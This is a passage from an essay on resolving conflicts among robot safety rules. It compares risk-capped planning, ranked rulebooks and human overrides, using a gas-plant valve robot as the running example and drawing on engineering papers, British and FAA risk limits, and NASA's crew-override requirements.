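Ono and Williams regard values of this kind as arbitrary in many practical cases, such as weighing a scientific discovery against the loss of a vehicle. They therefore prefer to cap the risk and then maximize performance.

A constrained Markov decision process is a general way to do this. It describes a mission as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It gives the robot a reward for progress and keeps a separate count of costs, whose expected total must not exceed a cap *d*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual way of solving it:

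*min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]*

The policy *π* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, *J_r* is its expected reward and *J_c* is its expected cost. The multiplier *λ* sets how heavily risk counts against reward. If *λ* is too low, the best policy exceeds the cap, so *λ* has to be raised. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training methods that raise it automatically when this happens.

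If the company caps the average risk of injury at 0.0001, the multiplier on injury risk in the gas plant settles at about 152 missions per injury, where the two routes are equally good. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that exceeding a limit improves performance by at most the multiplier times the excess. If the company raised its cap to 0.0002, the robot would close about 152 more valves in every 10,000 missions and injure one more person. The company therefore still has to compare injuries with missions when it chooses a cap, but it can see the rate of exchange and ask whether it can defend that rate.

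So far a failed mission has been only a loss to the company. Suppose each failure also leaves gas leaking and injures somebody with probability *q*. The total chance of an injury is then 0.001 + 0.05*q* on the short route and 0.00001 + 0.20*q* on the long one, so the short route is safer for people whenever *q* is above about 1 in 152. If one failure in twenty injures somebody, the total is 0.35% on the short route and 1.0% on the long one. A cap that counted only collisions would rule out the short route and make an injury nearly three times as likely. Neither route would meet a cap of 0.0001 on all injuries, so the situation would be infeasible, but comparing the totals would still identify the less dangerous route.

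Many constrained decision processes give less weight to harm that occurs later. With a discount of 1% per step, an injury a hundred steps into the mission counts for only 37% as much as one at the start. Discounting may make sense for money, but a worker has no reason to accept that a later injury matters less. Designers can leave the discount out when a mission has a definite end.

### What a limit on averages permits

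The long route is well within the cap of 0.0001 on average risk, and the short route exceeds it tenfold. The planner may nevertheless use both. If it takes the short route on a fraction *p* of missions, the average risk stays within the cap as long as

*0.001p + 0.00001(1 − p) ≤ 0.0001*

This allows the short route on about 9% of missions, and on those missions the worker faces ten times the stated limit. Overall, the robot closes the valve 81.4% of the time instead of 80%.

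*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of randomisation to landing on Mars. The planner had a 0.1% cap on the chance of a failed landing. One landing plan had a 0.016% chance of failure, and another had a 0.574% chance but a shorter drive afterwards to two scientific targets. The best mixture would send 849 of 1,000 landers to the safer site and 151 to the other. The riskier plan shortened the drive by only 0.7% for about 36 times the risk, yet the planner used it as often as the cap allowed, because the cap limits the total risk without requiring that the benefit justify it.

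Ono, El Chamie and colleagues acknowledge that a plan chosen by coin toss may exceed the risk limit from the viewpoint of somebody who already knows the result, such as a worker who sees the robot coming down the short route. Yuan (2026), in *Mobility Information Capacity of Multi-Robot Systems*, applies the risk limit to every manoeuvre separately, which would rule out the short route altogether. Giving up randomisation may make little difference, since Ono and colleagues found that it helped in only 37 of 200 randomly generated path-planning problems, often marginally.

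A limit on averages can also pool the risks of different places. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single cap on expected cost cannot guarantee safety in any particular state. A robot that is very safe in empty corridors could meet such a cap and still be dangerous in the one room where people work. Replacing the average with CVaR, an option mentioned in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), gives more weight to the worst outcomes, but the designer still has to decide whose outcomes to pool.

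Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that a planner may choose to fail even when a safer action is available. In one example, a controller has two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required chance of safety is 25%, the standard method chooses between them at random with equal probability. This achieves exactly 25%, although always choosing the second would achieve 50%. Because failing lowers the expected cost, the method fails as often as the constraint allows. A valve robot that saved battery power whenever a collision ended its run early could have the same incentive.

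Their remedy is to leave the costs of failed runs out of the calculation, since an airline gains nothing from saving fuel on a flight that crashes. In simulations of a delivery robot that had to succeed at least 60% of the time, this reduced the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. It removes the reward for failing, but somebody still has to set the maximum allowed chance of failure low enough for the harm in question.

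### How regulators weigh risk

British law has required this kind of weighing for decades. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would require, and must take the precaution unless these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

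In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, suggests that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally intolerable. It regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks between these limits are tolerable only if the company has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. These figures are guidelines, and meeting them does not by itself satisfy the company's legal duty.

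Because the limit is annual, a cap on risk per mission is of little use in judging one worker's risk at the gas plant without knowing how many missions he attends. If one injury in ten were fatal, a worker present for ten missions a year on the short route would reach the limit of 1 in 1,000. On the long route his annual risk would be 1 in 100,000, which is tolerable only if the company cannot reasonably reduce it further.

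The requirement of gross disproportion also changes the choice of route. Suppose the company counts a sacrifice as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. It could then justify the short route only if an injury counted for less than about 50 missions, instead of 152. The duty to keep reducing risk would stop a planner from using up its remaining risk budget for a trivial gain, as the Mars lander planner did. If a failed mission would itself injure people, those injuries should also count as risk to people, and the calculation may then favour the short route.

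In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches only if the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the general public on the ground is no more than 0.0001 per launch. Under this limit alone, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty would count the same as a 1 in a million chance of a hundred, and nearly all the risk could fall on a single household under the flight path. The FAA therefore also limits the risk to any member of the public to 1 in a million per launch and requires safeguards against failures with severe consequences. For people working at neighbouring launch sites, the individual limit is 1 in 100,000. Both regulators thus allow workers ten times the individual risk they allow the public.

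### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The figures for the two routes are invented, and a real company would struggle to obtain them. Confirming the long route's injury rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 missions without an injury. Engineers instead estimate these rates from component failures and models of error, and the estimates depend heavily on the rarest errors, for which engineers have the least data.

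The safety margin the robot needs can depend heavily on how engineers model its errors. A margin of 37 centimetres gives a 0.01% chance of crossing the boundary if errors follow a bell curve. If the engineers know only the average error and its standard deviation, the chance with the same margin could be as high as 6.7%, and they would need a margin of about 10 metres to guarantee a chance of 0.01% or less.

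Planners can guard against a mistaken model by assuming the least favourable probabilities that fit the evidence. Majumdar and Pavone explain that conditional value at risk (CVaR) already does a form of this, because it equals the highest average loss across a set of probability distributions. This protects people only if the set includes the true distribution. It can also keep a robot from doing its work, since a robot with a 10-metre margin could not operate in most rooms of a gas plant.

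When the risk of a route is uncertain, it may be better to gather more information before choosing. Bush and Wang (2017), in *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, describe a planning system for a relief convoy after an earthquake. The planner divides the map into squares and estimates the chance of crossing each one safely, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then sends scout vehicles to the squares where better information would most help it choose a route, and it can ask an operator to intervene if a risk may exceed a threshold. The calculation treats the squares as independent, which is doubtful after an earthquake because the same tremor can weaken every bridge on a road. Bush and Wang also note that such teams have not been thoroughly tested in uncertain conditions.

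Many decisions do not need precise figures. If the short route's true risk of injury were anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.002, the break-even point would be somewhere from 306 missions down to 75. A company that considers an injury worse than a thousand failed missions would take the long route across that whole range, provided that failures harm nobody. Uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for fixed limits, because whoever chose the two-metre limit had no better data.

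The case for weighing risk is much stronger for setting a robot's limits in advance than for letting the robot revise them during a mission. Engineers who compare the routes beforehand can test their assumptions and ask others to check them, while a robot comparing them in a leaking plant has to rely on its gas sensor, which may be faulty.

### One person's risk and another's benefit

If risk to people and mission value are added into a single total, enough completed missions can outweigh an injury to the maintenance worker, even if the company receives all the benefit. The worker could fairly object that closing valves elsewhere does not compensate him for the risk. This objection is weaker when the mission protects the people it endangers. If the gas would otherwise reach the worker, he benefits from the short route himself, but people who live under a rocket's flight path may gain nothing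 from the launch.

Supporters of weighing can answer by capping each person's risk as well as the total, as the British and American regulators do. The cap has to apply to a person's combined risk across missions. If the chance of injury is 0.0001 per mission, a worker who attends a hundred missions a year has about a 1% chance of injury that year, while a colleague in the control room has none. The company could rotate the job to spread the same risk more evenly, or pay for a shield beside the valve to reduce the risk for everyone. A cap does not give the worker a say in whether to accept the risk, and some people think his consent should count for more than any total.

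## The case for ranking rules so that conflicts are settled in advance

Ranking the rules settles in advance which one a robot follows when two conflict, whereas fixed limits leave it without a permitted action. Ranking also requires less information than weighing risks, which depends on probabilities that engineers often do not have. Engineers only have to put the rules in order, not decide how many completed missions an injury is worth. Anyone who can read the list can see which rules the robot will break to keep others, and can object before it does.

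### From Asimov's First Law to a planning program

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are ranked. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how a planning program could follow the first law. They worried about agents that carry out orders too literally, such as a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, or a construction robot that fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

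Their planner has three levels of priority. *Dont-disturb* constraints, conditions that the agent must never make false, come first. The human's order comes second. *Restore* constraints, conditions that the agent should put right when it has finished, come last. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it must refuse the order. If it can obey only by leaving a file uncompressed, it still obeys.

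A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of *C* that is true at the start is still true after each action. When the planner considers an action that might break such a constraint, it has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** the unwanted effect was already there at the start, so the action does not cause it.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
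- **Evade:** the constraint allows an alternative, and the planner brings that about. For example, if the agent may delete only files with a backup, it first copies the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

These constraints can never contradict one another because they forbid only new damage, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But this conclusion depends on Weld and Etzioni's assumptions that the agent has complete information and that nothing changes unless the agent acts. In the gas plant, the leak continues by itself, so a robot that waited outside would satisfy every *dont-disturb* constraint while the worker breathed the gas.

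Weld and Etzioni recognised that inaction can be as dangerous as action. They considered extending the constraints to harm that other people cause, but conjectured that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working. They left open how to relax their assumptions and how to handle trade-offs.

### How often reasonable rules collide

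When several robots and people are moving, rules that are easy to satisfy one at a time can become impossible to satisfy together. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, measured how often this happens in a simulated warehouse. The standard team had two drones, four carriers and two rovers, and four people walked among the robots and ignored them. Every robot had a safety filter, a control barrier function as described earlier. The filter kept robots half a metre from people, drones one metre, and hazardous loads two metres.

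The team recorded a conflict whenever a robot had no command that met all its limits, although it could have met each one separately. Conflicts made up 98% of the infeasible cases. Depending on the scenario, the robots broke a required distance in 20% to 70% of the runs. All 466 violations began within a second after one of the robots involved had been in a conflict. Only about 2% to 3% of all the robots' time steps came that soon after a conflict, so the association is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

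Better filters of the same kind would not remove every conflict. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues prove that when two robots approach a third from opposite sides, all three pairs can count as safe even though a collision is unavoidable, because each pair's limit assumes the middle robot can use all its braking for that pair. Training the robots' main controller together with the filter reduced the rate of infeasible cases by 18% to 41%, but conflicts still occurred.

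This is good evidence that rules will conflict, but the study did not test a ranking. When a robot had no permitted command, its filter minimised a penalty that weighted breaches of another robot's space and of a person's space equally. The team lists giving priority to people as a next step. This may not help with every violation, because in 56% to 68% of violations the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began. The results also come from a simulation in which people never step aside.

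### Slack and ranking with a wall behind the robot

The valve robot's rules can conflict even when only one person is nearby. Suppose the worker is 3 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second. At that distance, the gradual limit described earlier lets the gap shrink by no more than 0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to retreat at 0.5 metres per second or faster. If there is a wall directly behind it, the robot cannot retreat, and the situation is infeasible.

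Engineers can restore a solution with a slack variable *s*, the amount by which the robot may break the rule, and a penalty for using it. Let *v* be the robot's speed towards the worker, and suppose the main controller requests 1 metre per second. The filter chooses *v* and *s* to minimise

*(v − 1)² + ws²*, subject to *v ≤ −0.5 + s*, *v ≥ 0* and *s ≥ 0*.

The first term is the penalty for departing from the requested speed, and the weight *w* sets the penalty for breaking the limit. If *w* is 1, the best choice is *v* = 0.25, so the robot keeps advancing on a man who is walking towards it. If *w* is 2 or more, the robot stands still. A reviewer could not tell this from the weight alone. They would have to solve the problem, and the answer would change with the requested speed.

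A ranking that puts the distance rule above the task gives the same result at any requested speed. The robot first minimizes the breach of the distance rule, which here means standing still. It considers the task only after that, so it may keep turning the valve if its arm can reach without coming closer to the worker. Neither method can stop the worker from reaching the 2-metre limit a second later if he keeps walking.

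The two methods differ more when the robot has a choice of rules to break. Suppose the wall is 20 centimetres further back and has pipes on it, and a second rule forbids the robot to enter those extra 20 centimetres. With equal and very heavy penalties on both rules, the robot backs away at about 0.25 metres per second, which breaks both. If the rule on distance from people ranks higher, the robot uses the extra space and retreats at the full 0.5 metres per second until it reaches the pipes. That is sensible if the pipes carry water, but if they carry the toxic gas, the rule that seemed to protect equipment also protects the worker, and the engineers have ranked it too low.

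Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, combine the two methods in robots that help people with limited mobility to eat and wash. Limits such as the minimum distance from a person are hard, while preferences such as not blocking the user's view of the television have slack, so the robot can relax them when necessary. This in effect ranks the rules in two levels. In their simulations, a rival method treated every constraint as a barrier. It often generated so many barriers that no command satisfied them all, and the robot frequently stopped. Their own method could still get stuck if two hard limits conflicted, because hard limits have no slack.

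### Comparing plans like words in a dictionary

With more than two levels, engineers need a precise way to compare plans that break different rules. Lexicographic ordering does this in the way that a dictionary orders words, where the first letter that differs decides. Let *r₁* be a plan's score for breaking the top rule, *r₂* its score for the next, and so on, with 0 for full compliance. Then plan *x* is better than plan *y* if there is some rule *i* for which

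*rᵢ(x) < rᵢ(y)*, and *rⱼ(x) = rⱼ(y)* for every higher rule *j*.

A planner can apply ranked rules in stages. It finds the smallest possible breach of the top rule, discards every plan that breaches it more, and repeats this with the next rule.

Much minimum-violation planning, the search for the least bad plan when no plan satisfies every rule, is based on ranking the rules. An early paper, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), uses Asimov's laws as one of its examples. Its method gives each rule a reward and looks for the plan with the highest total. The total matches a ranking only if each reward is larger than all the lower ones combined. With rewards of 3, 2 and 2, the planner would break the top rule to keep the other two, but with 4, 2 and 1 it never would. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation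 Motion Planning* (2013) describes a test on a self-driving golf cart. The cart left its lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned. Without the road rules, the best path would have cut through the oncoming lane.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking rules is more practical than weighting them, because good weights depend heavily on the situation and engineers easily misinterpret them. Writing a separate exception for every possible conflict is often unmanageable too. A vehicle with 15 rules might keep or break them in 32,768 combinations, all of which a single ordered list covers.

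### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking of rules for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a score for how badly an outcome breaks it. The score for speeding might be the time spent above the limit, and the score for hitting people might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car that can no longer avoid a collision therefore still does better by braking. The method has no concept of infeasibility, because a vehicle has to do something even when every outcome is bad.

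In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths, listed here from shortest to longest:

| Path | Obstacle blocks the car | Car crosses the lane boundary | Car comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |

Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. If staying in the lane outranks keeping clear of the obstacle, B is the best path. If keeping clear outranks staying in the lane, C is best, and D ranks below C only because D is longer. Censi and colleagues tried both orders in a test car's planner. The car squeezed past a stationary vehicle under the first order and crossed the lane boundary under the second. An engineer can predict both results from the list without solving an equation.

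Rulebooks also let several parties share the work of writing the rules. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference that the rulebook has already settled: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A regulator could fix the safety priorities, and manufacturers could fill in the rest. However, adding a rule near the top can overturn earlier choices, so a company that discovers a serious hazard after an accident may have to review the whole list.

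The nuTonomy software had about 15 rules when the paper appeared. Its engineers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A list that long is much harder to check by reading. The designers of the aircraft system Auto GCAS also ranked their requirements but had far fewer.

A clear ranking can still be a bad one. In another experiment, the planner was driving a car at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane and both moving slowly towards the car. With its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions for which the car was at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its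 lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the company from liability but makes the impact harder. Censi and colleagues think such priorities should be set in regulations after a public debate, rather than chosen by engineers.

### Two people in equal danger

Ranking people above the robot does not determine which of two people it should help. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested such a ranking with small wheeled robots, one of which could predict danger while the others stood in for people. The stand-ins could not detect a virtual hole in the floor and drove towards it. Every half second, the first robot simulated about 30 of its possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead. If the person was equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous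 outcome for the person, even at some risk to itself.

In the team's illustration of this rule, falling into the hole scores 10 and a slow collision scores 4, so the robot should accept a collision to prevent a fall. With one person present, the robot headed the person off in every run. The team then added a second, the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post, gives the results of 33 runs:

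- The robot saved one of the two people in 16 runs.
- It saved both in 3 runs.
- It saved neither in 14 runs, although it had time to save one.

In videos of the failures, the robot started towards one person, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost the time it needed to reach either. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between two people because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should write it.

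Supporters of ranking can cite this experiment to show what happens when nobody settles a conflict in advance. But the robot did not need to rank the two people. It could have picked one at random and kept to that choice, which would also have been fairer than always preferring the same person. A planner that reconsiders every half second needs some rule against switching choices over small differences, however well its designers have ranked its other rules. The experiment is also not a pure test of ranking, because the robot added up scores for its goal and for the danger to others.

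Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision as an explicit ranking with humans above the robot. They then used a model checker to examine a choice among four actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the program selects an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. Engineers can therefore check a ranking as thoroughly as a simple fixed limit, provided that the proof takes the predictions as given.

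The proof covers only the next action. In a simplified version of the experiment on a grid, one human never fell into the hole and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move, made before it could detect any danger, took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot detect when an action will lead to a situation with only bad options. The valve robot would have the same weakness if it waited to apply its ranking until only bad options remained.

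### Trivial and serious breaches

Under a strict order, a robot may not breach a higher rule even slightly to prevent a large breach of a lower one. Suppose the distance rule ranks above the gas rule at the plant. If the robot could close the valve only by passing the worker at 1.99 metres instead of the required 2, it would have to stay back while the gas rose to five times its limit. Reversing the order does not help, because the robot would then run into the worker to keep the gas from exceeding its limit by the smallest measurable amount.

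Dennis and colleagues concede that their program cannot let a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, because it ranks any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot. Such a strict ranking may be acceptable when the robot is only a replaceable machine, but it is much less acceptable when both of the conflicting rules protect people.

The problem is also worse in the situations where engineers most want a ranking. Lower rules count only when plans tie on the higher ones. In ordinary operation, many plans keep the top rules completely, so they tie at zero. When every plan breaks the top rule, their scores usually differ at least slightly, and that difference determines which plan the robot chooses. If the worker is already within 2 metres, the robot would choose the plan that keeps it a millimetre further away, whatever happens to the gas. The same happens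 if the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, because two plans almost never have exactly the same chance.

Putting human safety first does not resolve this conflict either, because the gas and the robot both endanger the same man. Both risks fall within the top group of the illustrative ranking by Censi and colleagues, who put human safety first and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion.

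### Thresholds and partial orders

Engineers can answer much of this objection by splitting each rule according to severity. For the gas plant, a ranking might run as follows:

1. Keep the gas around the worker below a deadly concentration.
2. Stay at least half a metre from him.
3. Keep the gas below the workplace limit.
4. Stay at least 2 metres from him.

The robot would then pass him at 1.9 metres to keep the gas within the workplace limit, but would come within half a metre only to keep the gas below the deadly level. Whoever writes such a list still has to weigh the harm from gas against the harm from a collision, but only when setting a few thresholds, which safety engineers and the worker himself can discuss beforehand.

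A second kind of threshold makes the robot ignore small differences. This can go wrong if the planner simply compares plans in pairs. Suppose it ignores differences in distance of less than 10 centimetres and then prefers the plan with less exposure to gas:

- Plan A keeps the full distance and exposes the worker for three minutes.
- Plan B breaks the distance rule by 8 centimetres and exposes him for two minutes.
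- Plan C breaks it by 16 centimetres and exposes him for one minute.

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so the robot has no best plan and could keep switching among them.

Fixed bands prevent this. If all breaches of less than 10 centimetres count as one band and those from 10 to 20 as the next, A and B tie on distance, C comes last, and B wins. Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands of unequal width, mainly to make the calculation easier. They combine the band numbers into a single number, with the top rule in the leading digits, so an ordinary optimiser can search for the lowest total. The edges of the bands are arbitrary, however, and a breach of 9.9 centimetres falls in a different band from one of 10.1. Sensors are often too imprecise to tell the two apart, so noise could determine which rule is broken.

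Engineers can also leave some rules unranked. In the obstacle example, a rulebook that does not order the lane rule and the clearance rule still ranks path A last and C above D, but it does not compare B with either C or D. This partial order records only the priorities people agree on. A rulebook can combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also arranges safety rules in levels and gives each rule a weight. At the gas plant, harm to the worker from either source could share the top level, with damage to the robot and delay below it. The robot would weigh one danger to the worker against the other, but it could never accept more danger to him to finish the mission faster.

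A partial order of rules may leave several plans unranked against each other, and Halder and colleagues point out that something must then choose one. Censi and colleagues expect developers to add priorities until no ambiguity is left. If the remaining plans endanger one man in different ways, such as exposing him to more gas or bringing a robot closer to him, he may have a better claim than a developer to choose between them.

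## The case for leaving the decision with the people at risk

When every remaining plan endangers the maintenance worker in the gas plant, those who put human authority first would let him choose between the dangers. He may know of a recess in the wall behind him, or that his mask is nearly out of air. The engineer who set the distance limit could not have known these things. The worker will also be the one injured if the choice is wrong, so he has a strong reason to choose carefully.

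John Stuart Mill gave a classic argument for respecting such choices in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if he knows about the danger and the harm is not certain, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Overruling him then would be paternalism, interfering with a competent adult for his own good. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly. A worker who has been breathing toxic gas may fall under the second exception.

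People accept very large risks for a purpose. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026), NASA's threshold for losing the crew on each of its first two Artemis Moon landings is about 1 in 30, and NASA has no way to rescue astronauts who get stranded. One such mission could carry about 33 times the risk of death that Britain's workplace-safety regulator considers generally intolerable for a worker over a whole year. If this is defensible, it is largely because astronauts know the odds and volunteer. It would then seem odd to give the worker no say in whether a robot may pass him at 1 metre instead of 2, although he would have only seconds to decide, while astronauts have years.

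### Stopping, taking control and setting aside a limit

The three kinds of override make different demands on the design.

| | Stopping the machine | Taking control | Setting aside a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Anyone nearby | A trained operator | The people the limit protects, or someone entitled to act for them |
| Confirmation | None | A clear signal of who is now driving | A second, deliberate action |
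| How it ends | Someone restarts the machine on purpose | The operator hands control back | The permission expires |

A stop button has to work when the main controller has failed, so engineers usually give it a separate circuit, like the relay on Anderson and Dennis's pond robot. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it. Requiring a password or confirmation to stop the machine would waste time when a person is about to be hit.

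Taking control requires more equipment and skill. The operator needs a current view of the surroundings, controls that respond predictably, and practice in using them. The designers must also decide which limits still apply. In the switchgear study by Liu and colleagues, the operator steered the robot's arms throughout, but the safety filter still corrected the commands. A person can therefore drive a machine without the power to waive its limits.

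Overriding a safety limit leaves the machine working with less protection. On US warships, a "battle short" switch bypasses interlocks that would otherwise shut down essential equipment, for example when it overheats. A commander may prefer a radar that burns out in ten minutes to one that shuts off while a missile is approaching. The sailors working next to the radar face more danger from a fire than the person who throws the switch, but they would also be aboard if the ship sank.

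### Permission with conditions

Suppose the gas company lets the worker reduce the robot's distance limit from 2 metres to half a metre. It could attach conditions, such as a top speed of 0.2 metres per second and a touch sensor that cuts the power. At that speed the robot stops within 12 centimetres. The worker would give up some protection but keep most of it.

A time limit keeps one permission from becoming permanent, but it can cause problems when it expires. Suppose the permission lasts a minute and runs out when the robot is 1 metre from the worker, with the valve half closed. The 2-metre limit applies again, and the robot is already breaking it. The gradual safety filter described earlier would make it let go of the valve and back away at 0.5 metres per second or faster. Designers have to decide in advance whether the robot should finish the job or leave at once, and the robot should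 warn the worker before the time is up.

Asking the worker to repeat a signal makes the robot less likely to act on a misreading. If it misreads 1 wave in 50, it will misread both waves only 1 time in 2,500, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because the same smoke or bulky gloves could cause both. Repeating the signal also keeps the worker in the gas for a few more seconds.

European machinery law already contains conditions of this kind. If a machine has to run with a guard removed, its mode selector must disable all other modes and allow dangerous movements only in conditions of reduced risk and only while the operator holds a control. The machine therefore stops if the operator faints. This works well for someone adjusting a press, but in the gas plant the robot would stop just when the worker could no longer save himself.

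A log of each waiver should record who gave it, which limit it affected, and what the sensors showed at the time. Engineers can then see whether workers waive a limit once a year or at every visit. If they waive it at every visit, the limit probably needs changing, or the company is pressuring people to ignore it.

Not everyone should have the same powers over a robot. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) replace Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three that apply to real workplaces. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles, not simply obey whoever gives an order. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. In the gas plant,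 a visitor might be allowed to stop the robot, a trained operator to drive it, and the worker to reduce his own distance limit.

Some limits protect too many people for one of them to waive. If two workers are near the valve, the robot can keep a separate distance limit for each, so that one worker's permission does not let it move closer to the other. It cannot divide the risk of an explosion this way. If the gas is flammable, a rule against sparks protects everyone in the building, so one worker should not be able to waive it.

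### NASA's rule for crews

*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) sets out what a spacecraft needs before it may carry people. The crew, who are themselves in danger, must be able to override high-level automation, including automatic aborts that would end their mission, whenever the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

The exception is narrow because it applies only when the handover itself would be catastrophic, however unwise the crew's decision. On this wording, designers could block a change to manual control if the spacecraft would break up during the handover, but not merely because the software usually makes better decisions. The rule is less clear about a handover that goes smoothly but makes a crash two minutes later much more likely. NASA leaves the details to each programme and the agency's technical authorities, who record them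 in a certification plan, so even here engineers decide in advance how far the crew's authority extends.

A separate rule requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and the direction it points, except during the atmospheric part of ascent if structural and heating limits remove any benefit. NASA explicitly rejects designs that only let the crew choose among options offered by the automatic guidance, so a touchscreen with three suggested landing sites would not be enough. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and command the flight control system directly. They also need displays, instruments or windows that show what the spacecraft is doing.

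The standard protects astronauts from their own slips while leaving them free to make deliberate choices. A spacecraft has to tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator without a catastrophe, even after one of its systems has failed.

Other rules cover situations like the one in the gas plant, where a machine approaches a person. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the astronauts must at least be able to tell it to hold, continue or break away. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, a handbook page that lists the standard's rules, includes a similar rule for the Moon, where astronauts on the surface must be able to monitor an uncrewed lander as it comes down and send any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe. The three spacecraft commands might suit the maintenance worker too, since he could learn them in a few minutes and would not have to drive the robot.

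The crew's authority does not cover everyone a launch endangers. The standard defines a catastrophic event by harm to the crew and passengers, so the exception to the override rule does not mention people on the ground. Safety officials protect them with systems that can destroy an off-course rocket. If a rocket has such a system, the crew cannot veto the destruct command. The spacecraft must start an abort automatically when the command arrives, and the explosion must be delayed long enough for the crew to escape.

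### Why engineers dispute manual control

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of slides from 2011, lists manual control, fault tolerance and crew escape among the few requirements that "always generate the most consternation". One underlying dispute is whether NASA should require particular features or only a level of reliability. If automation is shown to be reliable enough, a manual backup may look like unnecessary weight. The slides justify requiring some features on the grounds that nobody can validate the reliability analysis. Defenders of fixed limits make much the same argument about complex software in general.

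Engineers also doubt that manual control is useful in every phase of flight. The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle let astronauts steer during the ascent, but no crew had ever done so. Flight rules prohibited manual steering for the Shuttle's first 90 seconds, and it was of little use around the time when air pressure on the vehicle peaked. NASA's 1998 requirements called for manual control in all phases of flight, but by 2008 the agency had added the present exception for the ascent.

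A control that nobody has used may still be worth having, because astronauts need it only when the automation fails. But it will not help them if it depends on the software that has failed. A fully independent backup is expensive. NASA's Ares rocket team decided that the rocket's short flight did not justify separate backup flight software, but the Orion capsule team wanted a backup with different hardware and software, as well as some manual controls for an emergency return to Earth.

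Extra protection can also create problems for the people it is meant to help. An early version of NASA's rules required spacecraft to tolerate two human errors of any kind. The agency's Crew Office objected that some of the resulting measures on the International Space Station were "over-bearing" and did little for safety. Guarding against every kind of error had made the system more complicated and so more prone to other errors. NASA narrowed the rule to cover only accidental actions.

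### The dispute over the lunar lander

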